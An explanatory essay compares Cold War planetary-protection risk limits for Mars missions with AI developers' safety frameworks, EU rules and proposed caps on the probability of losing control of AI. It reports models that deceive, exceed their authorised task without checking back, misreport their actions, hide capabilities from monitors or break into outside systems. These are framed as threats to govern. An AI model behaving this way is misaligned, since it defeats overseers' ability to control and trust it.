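The Florence meeting included scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Belgium and Britain, who each gave their best estimates for the quantities in the calculation. COSPAR then adopted two interim limits, quoted in the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*. The chance that a landing craft carried even one living organism was to be below 1 in 10,000. The chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter would hit the planet by accident was to be no more than 3 in 100,000.

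These limits applied to each spacecraft, so the total risk would still have grown with the number of launches, as it does with limits on each reactor or warhead. COSPAR's next rule limited the total chance of contaminating a planet to 1 in 1,000 during the "period of biological exploration", the years scientists expected the search for life to take. The National Academies report *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) dates the change of policy to 1967, while the earlier report dates the 1-in-1,000 figure to 1969.

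### The calculation

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman worked out the mathematics behind the early limits. They supposed that it might take 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters to determine whether Mars had life, and looked for a standard of cleanliness that would probably keep the planet uncontaminated until that was known. If these 90 missions equally shared a total contamination risk of 1 in 1,000, each could run a risk of about 1 in 90,000. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968), in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, named a second assumption, that detecting life mattered more than anything else a mission might achieve.

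For a single mission, a later version of the calculation multiplies six quantities:

*P*<sub>c</sub> = *N* × *R* × *P*<sub>S</sub> × *P*<sub>I</sub> × *P*<sub>R</sub> × *P*<sub>g</sub>

*N* is the number of microbes aboard before sterilisation, and *R* is the fraction that survives it. The other four terms are the chances that a microbe survives the journey, that the spacecraft reaches the surface, that the microbe gets out alive, and that it then grows. The result, *P*<sub>c</sub>, is the chance of contamination, as long as it is much smaller than 1. Analysts repeat the calculation for each source of microbes and add the results, first for one mission and then for all missions.

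The table applies this to a lander that is certain to reach Mars. The spore counts are the National Academies' figures for the two Viking landers, which NASA launched in 1975. (Spores are dormant bacteria that resist heat.) The chances that a spore survives the journey and gets out are invented. The growth figures come from American scientific advisers in 1970 and 1978.

| | Cleaned only | Cleaned and heated | Cleaned only, 1978 growth estimate |
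|---|---|---|---|
| Spores on the lander's surfaces | 300,000 | 30 | 300,000 |
| Chance that a spore survives the journey | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Chance that it gets out alive | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that it grows on Mars | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Result | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

In the first column, the expected number of spores that take hold is one, which means about a 63% chance that at least one does. Heating the lander lowers that chance to 1 in 10,000. But with the lower growth estimate, even an unheated lander appears a hundred times safer than the heated one did in 1970. The estimated risk therefore depended more on the chance of growth, which nobody could measure, than on anything engineers did.

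*The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model* (Chamberlain, 1967) calculated the probability of contaminating Mars during a planned mission unrelated to the later Voyager probes to the outer planets. The full calculation included many possible accidents, such as gas from the steering jets drifting down to Mars, a meteorite smashing the orbiter, and the orbit decaying before the quarantine ended. Chamberlain conceded that the chance of having overlooked an important route of contamination might exceed the tiny probabilities in the model. Four decades later, Ord and colleagues made the same point about safety arguments in general.

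### National shares and the Viking landers

COSPAR divided the budget of 1 in 1,000 between countries. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) gives the American share as 4.4 in 10,000 for each planet of interest. The Soviet Union reportedly had the same share, with 1.2 in 10,000 for everyone else. Those two figures are less well documented, but the three shares add up to 1 in 1,000.

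NASA's quarantine officer then allotted part of the American share to each mission. Mariner 9, which went into orbit around Mars in 1971, was allowed a risk of 0.71 in 10,000. NASA later estimated that the mission's risk had been 0.39 in 10,000, and that earlier American flights to Mars had added almost nothing. Hall gives the allocation for Viking as 1 in 10,000 for each of two launches. If both used their full allocation, the total would be 2.39 in 10,000, leaving about 2 in 10,000 for all later American missions, enough for two more launches like Viking.

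If a mission was going to exceed its allocation, its engineers could avoid cancelling it by cleaning the spacecraft more thoroughly, or by aiming it further from the planet and correcting its course later. Orbiter and flyby teams often met their limits with reliable guidance alone, which was cheaper than sterilising the spacecraft. A cap on risk let engineers choose between these methods, which a rule requiring every spacecraft to be sterilised in an oven would not have allowed.

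Landers had no such alternative. For Viking, technicians first cleaned each lander's surfaces until no more than 300,000 spores remained. They then heated each lander in a custom-built oven at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018). The heat was meant to cut the number of spores by a factor of 10,000, to no more than 30 per lander. NASA relied on the known effect of the heating rather than counting the spores that remained.

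NASA assumed in its rules that heating at 125°C would cut the number of living spores tenfold every half hour on exposed surfaces and every five hours inside solid material. Four tenfold cuts would therefore take 2 hours on the surface and 20 hours inside. COSPAR's 1964 limit was much harder to meet, because going from 300,000 spores to a 1-in-10,000 chance of even one surviving takes about nine and a half tenfold cuts, or more than 47 hours for spores inside solid material. The later budget was easier to meet because it allowed for microbes that would die on the way or fail to grow.

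### What each side knew about the other

The Soviet Union hit the Moon with its Luna 2 probe in September 1959 and said it had decontaminated the craft. Two months later Sagan asked a Soviet scientist, G. F. Gause, how they had done it. Gause replied that every manufacturer of canned food knew the methods, and compared further details to a drug company's trade secrets.

A Soviet flight to Venus raised more serious doubts. Venus 3 left Earth in November 1965, failed before it could complete its mission, and apparently hit the planet. The Soviet Union said afterwards that it had sterilised the landing capsule, but gave no figures. Schalkowsky (1966), in *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities*, tried to work out the risk with NASA funding. In the worst case, the unsterilised main spacecraft had certainly entered the atmosphere, and there was a 50% chance that it had recontaminated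 the capsule. With a 1-in-100 chance that microbes got out alive and a 1-in-10 chance that they grew, the risk was

(1 + 0.5) × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.5 in 1,000.

One flight would then have exceeded the total risk that NASA supported allowing for 100 missions to Venus. Schalkowsky's lower estimate, which assumed that only the capsule reached the planet, was 5 in 100,000, or one-thirtieth as large. So the Americans could not tell whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit badly or, by the standard of a single flight, only slightly.

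Some American scientists thought the United States should respond by relaxing its rules. *Planetary Contamination II*, a 1967 article, argued that American precautions could not reduce the risk below the level Soviet flights had already created. It proposed that the United States aim only to keep its own contribution to the risk well below the Soviet one, and use cheaper methods than heat if the Soviet Union would not release details.

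The argument works against very strict limits but not against moderate ones. Suppose Soviet flights had already run a 1.5 in 1,000 risk of contaminating Mars. Cutting the American risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would lower the total only from 1.6 to 1.51 in 1,000, but letting it rise to 1 in 100 would multiply the total by about seven. NASA still heated the Viking landers to sterilize them eight years later.

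The Americans kept secrets too. In 1959 the biologist Joshua Lederberg wanted to send a Soviet colleague the minutes of meetings on contamination, and an official of the National Academy of Sciences strongly advised against it. Much of the American research on sterilising spacecraft took place at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory, and according to NASA's history, the classified results could have helped the Soviet Union understand American weapons. Both countries wanted to prevent contamination, but the knowledge this required overlapped with knowledge about weapons. Sharing methods for keeping AI under control could raise the same difficulty if they reveal how a system works.

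The Soviet Union became more open in 1972, when V. I. Vashkov described its sterilization of Mars landers at a COSPAR meeting in Madrid. He said technicians treated the parts with heat or radiation, assembled them in clean rooms under ultraviolet light, and exposed the finished lander to a poisonous gas for six hours at 50°C. Hall found this believable because it matched Soviet publications. But Vashkov did not give the temperature or duration of the heating, which mattered because gas cannot reliably reach microbes sealed inside solid parts. Launching countries were supposed to report their estimated risks to COSPAR, but Hall wrote in the mid-1970s that COSPAR had not yet achieved full cooperation.

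### What Article IX added

The United States and the Soviet Union joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. Article IX requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of the Moon and other celestial bodies when exploring them, and to take appropriate measures where necessary. This turned a scientific recommendation into a legal duty, but the article does not define harmful contamination or set a probability limit. Barengoltz and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the treaty itself contained the 1-in-1,000 limit.

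IDA, a research institute that advises the American government, explains that following COSPAR's policy is an accepted way to comply with Article IX but is not legally required. In 2017 the United Nations committee on outer space described the policy as a "reference standard" without making it binding. As with nuclear reactors after the Vienna Declaration, states accepted a general duty in a treaty and left the more specific standard outside it.

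### Why COSPAR gave up the probabilities

The main problem was estimating the chance that a microbe would grow. According to the National Academies, estimates for Mars varied by a factor of 10 billion between 1964 and 1978. The Viking landers caused some of the change, because they found no organic matter in the soil and detected signs of a chemical that would destroy it. Advisers to NASA then lowered their estimates so far that most missions to other planets could meet their contamination limits without sterilisation.

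An advisory committee of the Space Science Board, quoted by Barengoltz and colleagues, called it "inappropriate" to assign numerical probabilities to phenomena that were "qualitatively unknown". It still gave a growth probability of less than 1 in 100 trillion for the outer planets, solely so that NASA could show on paper that it was complying. By then the estimate no longer tested whether a mission was safe enough, because scientists had already decided that it was and supplied a number to match.

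Another weakness of the budget was that a mission's allocation depended on how many more missions planners expected. A change in a space agency's plans could therefore alter the risk a spacecraft was allowed to run, even if nothing about the spacecraft or the planet had changed.

In 1981 Barengoltz and colleagues proposed sorting missions into five categories by destination and type. NASA took the idea to COSPAR, which adopted it in 1984. A mission to a place of no biological interest had no requirements, a Jupiter probe needed only paperwork, and a Mars lander had to meet detailed controls. Capability thresholds for AI similarly replace a probability with a category.

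COSPAR kept some numerical limits. By the early 2000s, a Mars lander that was not looking for life could carry up to 300,000 spores on its surfaces, while one that was looking for life had to meet Viking's limit of 30 spores after heating. Technicians can check the larger limit by swabbing a spacecraft and growing what they collect. These limits are imperfect proxies, because such methods can miss as many as 99% of the microbes in a population.

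COSPAR also kept probability limits for orbiters, which must have at least a 99% chance of staying in orbit for 20 years and a 95% chance of staying for 50, unless they are clean enough to be allowed to crash. Engineers can use well-tested physics to calculate how long an orbit will last, but nobody had a similarly reliable way to calculate the growth of bacteria on Mars.

### Did the limit work, or was little at stake?

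No one has found microbes from Earth growing on Mars, but this is poor evidence that the limit worked. A small colony could easily have gone undetected. And if the 1978 growth estimates were right, Mars would probably have stayed uncontaminated even if no lander had been heat-sterilized.

The evidence that the limit changed behaviour is better for the United States than for the Soviet Union. NASA assigned a risk to each mission, and engineers spent years developing components that could survive heat sterilisation. The effect on the Soviet Union is much harder to judge, because it said it was sterilising spacecraft before COSPAR set any limit, and its own biologists had reasons to want an uncontaminated Mars.

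Neither country gave up much military strength by complying. Sterilising a Mars lander didn't weaken a country's missiles, even though the rockets were closely related to missiles and the Pentagon opposed sharing data about space. A book review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal, conceded that planetary protection "may have little direct application" to military work. But the countries also competed for prestige, and sterilising a spacecraft could delay a mission or make it fail. NASA's engineers resented the rules for the Moon for this reason, but NASA still kept the rules for Mars.

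The low stakes also explain why the arrangement could survive suspected cheating. If the Soviet Union saved time by sending a poorly sterilized probe, the United States might lose the race to land first, and scientists everywhere might lose an experiment. NASA could keep its own landers clean without endangering the country. A government that believed its rival was secretly running large risks to build a decisive weapon would find it much harder to keep to its own share of the accepted risk.

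## The thresholds AI developers and the European Union use now

Companies that build advanced AI mostly decide for themselves how much risk their models may pose to everyone else. They explain these decisions in published safety policies, usually called frameworks. Most of the frameworks followed promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union and California now attach legal duties to these frameworks.

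### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments. According to the UK government, each agreed to publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

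The second promise resembles a risk cap, because a company that kept it might have to give up a model it wanted. But each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". The commitments let a company base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, its safeguards, the setting in which people use it, or an estimate of risk (quoted in Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). A company could therefore comply without naming a probability.

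The UK government announced that 27 countries had agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. They meant to do so before the next summit, in France in February 2025. That month, Raman and colleagues wrote that there was still no common definition or scale of intolerable risk. Governments do not appear to have agreed on any thresholds since.

### Capabilities in place of probabilities

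*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. The scores reflect what companies wrote, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

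The leading frameworks use capability thresholds instead of probabilities of harm. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers required safeguards. It still implies a probability, even if nobody writes one down. Suppose a model past the threshold would have a 10% yearly chance of escaping human control without safeguards. A developer that requires safeguards able to stop nine in ten escapes accepts a 1% yearly risk, while one that requires safeguards able to stop only half accepts 5%. Both could use the same threshold and call the remaining risk acceptable.

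Companies have good reason to avoid probabilities, because nobody knows how to estimate them well. COSPAR gave up most of its probability limits for a similar reason. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that reactor engineers' methods assume analysts can list the ways a system may fail. Listing them is much harder for a general-purpose AI system, which people use for almost anything.

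Testers can measure capabilities, but Raman and colleagues call them an imperfect proxy for risk. Capability thresholds also make it hard for outsiders to notice if a company becomes more willing to take risks. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated risk tolerance would make any weakening of standards visible. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

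### One threshold, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The third is the most closely related to loss of control. OpenAI is concerned that AI able to speed up AI research could create new dangers faster than people could find them, including dangers to human control of the AI.

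| | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model is a superhuman AI researcher, or it speeds up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months |
| Required safeguard | Security controls | Safeguards and security controls that OpenAI had not yet specified |
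| If the safeguard is missing | OpenAI does not deploy the model | OpenAI halts further development |

OpenAI first runs automated tests. Staff then send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group may consult outside experts. It makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the decision.

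The speed trigger for the Critical threshold could take effect late. OpenAI's example of progress at five times the 2024 rate is a new generation of models every four weeks instead of every twenty. If that pace must last three months to meet the threshold, OpenAI could build about three more generations before the rule requires it to stop. The other Critical trigger, a superhuman AI researcher, is supposed to give an earlier warning.

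The High threshold has a different weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, notes that a model with High self-improvement capability triggers only security controls. These mainly make the model harder to steal and do less to address misbehavior while its owner is using it. The abilities most directly involved in a loss of control, such as resisting shutdown and undermining safeguards, had no thresholds of their own in 2025. OpenAI listed them as subjects for further research.

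OpenAI has since written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian law. The framework includes three tiers for loss of control. A tier 3 model outperforms the top human experts on most complex projects, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably tell whether it is evading human control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

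Testing for tier 3 is difficult because a model that can deceive its monitors could also hide the abilities that would put it in tier 3. OpenAI partly addresses this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever the company cannot rule that out. This provides a safety margin only if testers realise that they might be wrong.

### The first model to reach a Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply this approach in August 2026, when it decided that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. If a model was Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards.

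Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended a significant number of research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards.

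The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that computing power to make its models more capable.

But OpenAI was still working out its standard for Critical models when it already had a model that probably needed that standard. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Ziosi and colleagues write that in established risk management, an organisation decides during planning how much risk is acceptable, before it analyses the risk. A company that decides once it has a valuable model waiting has a motive to choose a standard that the model can meet.

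A capability threshold also gives little protection if the developer underestimates the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI has proposed making developers prepare their arguments earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run of the kind it had paused. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case would still require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

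### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an AI model is the risk it adds to what other models and tools already create. When OpenAI's advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning how dangerous rivals' models are and how well their owners guard them.

This makes some sense for misuse. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a terrorist can use that model, so OpenAI protects fewer people by making its own refuse.

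The same reasoning fails for loss of control, because each system can escape on its own. Suppose a rival's system has a 5% chance of escaping human control and OpenAI's has a 1% chance. If the escapes are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is about 6%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its system was almost as risky as its rival's, that chance would rise to nearly 10%.

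A standard based on marginal risk can also let the accepted risk rise with each release. Suppose every developer agrees to release a model only if it is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest model already in use. If the first model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the tenth release after it could have a 2.6% chance and the twentieth a 6.7% chance, even if every developer followed the rule. A fixed cap of 1% would have stopped the first increase. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

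OpenAI avoids this drift in part of its framework by using baselines from fixed years. It judges a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research against the productivity of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. A rival's reckless release does not change either baseline. OpenAI uses a moving baseline only when it judges how strong its safeguards need to be.

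### Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards

OpenAI's framework also has a clause for when a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why a company might want such a clause.

OpenAI committed to using the clause only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

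In the race model, the laggard wins by cutting its safety further than the leader. A company that keeps its promise to stay more protective than its rival can't do that, so two companies that both keep this promise couldn't push each other's standards down step by step. But one careless company could still lead all the others to lower their standards almost to its own level.

The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from using the clause for most loss-of-control risks. In the earlier example, relaxing its safeguards raised the chance of an escape from about 6% to nearly 10%, an increase that is hard to call anything but meaningful. However, OpenAI makes this judgment itself, and it has not said how large an increase would be meaningful.

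Other developers have had similar clauses. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework stated that the company's decision to adopt the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised their policies.

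OpenAI's clause still seems to be in force. The company left it out of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but wrote there that it would also keep using the older framework. It does not appear to have published a finished rewrite of the older framework by early December 2026.

OpenAI would have less reason to keep the clause if every developer had to meet the same standard. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. It also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

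### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also shown that it will sometimes delay a model while its rivals keep competing. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for instructions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported what it had done.

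OpenAI gave up a planned launch and publicly admitted that its newest model was in some ways worse than the last one. The adjustment clause did not require it to match a rival's lower standards, and in this case it kept to its own. This is some evidence that competition does not always push a developer down to the standard of its least careful rival.

OpenAI gave up fairly little by waiting, though. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new version. The company was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and another accident could have hurt it far more than a late launch. A developer that cared only about its reputation might have made the same choice. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if waiting meant falling a year behind.

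It is also hard to tell how strict OpenAI's "bar" is. The *Preparedness Framework* lets developers argue that a model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception, but OpenAI decides how much deception is too much. Comparing a model with its predecessor is better than comparing it with a careless rival's model, because the standard cannot fall if each version must be at least as safe as the last. But if the predecessor had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a new version with the same risk would pass.

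Cancelling a release also removes only part of the danger. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during a test, before OpenAI had released it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged this when announcing the decision, saying the company wanted development to be safe internally as well as after release.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks that could affect society widely. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each signatory must give its framework to the EU's AI Office, the part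 of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Under the code, a developer must explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and it must allow a safety margin. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. This rule applies before anything goes wrong and regardless of the developer's intent, so it is much closer to a cap on accepted risk than to a ban on causing a disaster. But the code does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

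OpenAI implements these requirements by promising not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgment wrong. This document makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because of a rival, it would still have to show European regulators that the remaining risk is acceptable.

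OpenAI defines the harm in this framework much more precisely than the probability. Severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition's only requirement for probability is that a risk be "foreseeable and material". Two developers could use the same definition even if one accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an incident and the other accepted a 1 in 20 chance.

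The code does ask developers to estimate risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code never defines these methods and that experts disagree about what they are. Two developers could therefore assess similar models in good faith, reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and both claim to have followed the code.

### Whether anyone can overrule a developer

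The European Commission can overrule a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable, although developers do not need its approval to release a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model and request measures to reduce a systemic risk if it finds serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were scheduled to begin in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use them.

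Under the new American rule for reactors, the NRC must accept an applicant's risk targets before it grants a licence. The European Commission, by contrast, may have to act after a model is already in use. Without an agreed probability, it would have to show by some other means that a risk is too high. Recalling a model would also do little good if it had already escaped human control.

California relies more heavily on the companies' own frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, its law requires large developers to publish these frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a precise promise than a promise to act "as appropriate", so the law may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. If a framework allows a company to relax its safeguards when a rival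 does, the company could do so without violating it.

These laws also cover only some of the projects that people worry about in a race between countries. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally. The European act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An American or Chinese government project that never entered the European market could therefore run a high risk of losing control of its AI without breaking the act, even though an escaped system could still do damage in Europe.

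## Proposals to cap the probability of losing control of AI

Some people outside the companies have proposed a maximum probability of losing control of AI, which neither the European code nor OpenAI's frameworks set. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that the US government could limit each company to a risk of about 1% a month. The computer scientist Stuart Russell would allow about 1 in 100 million a year. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together run a risk of about 30% a year, or 30 million times what Russell would allow.

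### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It wrote its proposal in the week after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement and offered the government four options. Three of them limit things that an auditor can count or date:

- a temporary pause
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for safety research
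- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research

The fourth option is a risk cap. The group thinks it would be the best of the four if the government ran it well, but also the hardest to run.

Under the cap, the government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to a company's systems as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from the company's plans over a set period, meaning the chance that those plans lead to human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company whose average exceeded the limit would have to change its plans, perhaps by adding monitoring, choosing a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model it had found misbehaving.

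The figure of 1% comes from an example. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during those months at 75%, and thinks a risk cap could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the chance of getting through 17 months without a takeover is

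0.99<sup>3 × 17</sup> = 0.99<sup>51</sup> ≈ 0.60,

which leaves a 40% chance of a takeover. At full speed, a 75% risk over 18 months works out at about 2.5% per company per month, so the cap would remove a little over half of the monthly risk.

These numbers are consistent only if the slower version also takes about 17 months. If the cap stretched the same progress over 30 months, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would reach a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of about 0.6% a month for each company.

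The calculation also assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If all three used the same flawed training method and would either all fail or all succeed, the total risk over 17 months would be about 16%. The 1% figure is a monthly average, and the group would set the monthly maximum higher because it expects the early months to be safer. A company that ran a 0.5% risk in each of the first 12 months could run about 2.2% in each of the last five and have the same total risk as if it had run 1% every month.

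The AI Futures Project concedes that its limit of 1% a month is "enormously high". It is about 14,000 times the rate allowed by American aviation rules, which accept a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Even so, the group thinks companies might find the limit extremely hard to meet. They would need plans for a training run that produces a far more capable model than expected, and assessors would have to believe that managers would follow those plans.

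### Why the limit depends on China

The group chose 1% based on how far the United States could lower the risk alone if China did not regulate its own companies, not because it thinks people should tolerate that much risk.

The group estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. But Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods, so the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The United States could spend that year on safety. A limit strict enough to cause a longer delay would let Chinese projects, which it would not cover, take the lead.

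The United States could therefore tighten its limit if China adopted similar rules, and relax it if China sped up AI development. OpenAI has a similar clause that lets it adjust its safeguards when a rival is careless, but here a government would decide. A limit that rises whenever a rival speeds up cannot stop a race from raising the risk, although the public would at least see how much risk the race had added.

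The United States also has a reason not to relax the cap too readily. The group thinks American companies could not stop a determined government from stealing their models, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead.

An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, and would let governments base the limit on the danger instead of the size of a lead. But governments could not adopt the domestic figure unchanged. If six companies each ran a 1% risk every month for ten years, the chance of a takeover would be more than 99.9%. To keep the total to 1%, each company's monthly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 70,000.

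The group also expects an agreement to be harder to set up. The United States could choose its own assessors, but China would have to accept them too, and both countries would probably demand more access than a domestic regulator needs. If they had to stop quickly and had not prepared ways to check each other, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips.

### Russell's limit and the reactor figure behind it

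Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, explained in The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) why developers should have to prove that their risk of causing extinction or loss of control is below 1 in 100 million a year. He said that society accepts a 1 in 1 million chance per year that a nuclear plant melts down, and that the best plants achieve 1 in 10 million. Extinction is far worse than a meltdown, so the limit should be stricter. He thought giant asteroids might cause an extinction about once in 500 million years, and he chose a limit between that risk and the risk from the best reactors.

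Russell's reactor figure is stricter than what regulators ask for. The NRC benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 100 times looser than 1 in 1 million. Engineers calculate risks of about 1 in 1 million for the best plants now running and close to 1 in 10 million for some new designs. Russell seems to have taken these estimates as the level of risk society has decided to accept. He has given that level as 1 in 10 million in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) and as 1 in 1 million in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* (Koch).

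The correction matters if the limit for AI is derived from the one for nuclear reactors. In Whitworth's interview, Russell wanted the limit for extinction to be 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for meltdowns. Starting from the American benchmark, that gives a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million a year, at least 100 times looser than the one he proposed.

The asteroid argument does not depend on reactors, but it has the weakness that people have lived with the risk of asteroids because they could do little about it, not because they judged it acceptable.

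A similar comparison can produce a much stricter limit. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from British rules on nuclear waste, under which a yearly risk above 1 in 1 million of killing about five people is unacceptable. If the limit must shrink in proportion to the number of deaths, the risk of killing everyone should be no more than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. The paper argues that the limit should be far lower still because society should be especially averse to very large disasters.

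The table shows what each limit would allow, assuming that the disaster kills all 8 billion people. (An AI takeover might not.)

| Limit | Total yearly risk | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: 1% a month for each of three companies | 30% | 2.4 billion |
| The American reactor benchmark, applied to extinction | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Russell: 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
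| *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* | Far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | Far below 0.00001 |

Nobody could currently show that a powerful AI system meets Russell's limit. If a flaw in the developer's safety argument would mean a 10% risk, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10 million, and no argument about AI warrants that much confidence. Even in established engineering, such probabilities are about the smallest that people try to estimate. *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites an international electrical standard that classes a failure as "incredible" if its yearly chance is below 1 in 10 million.

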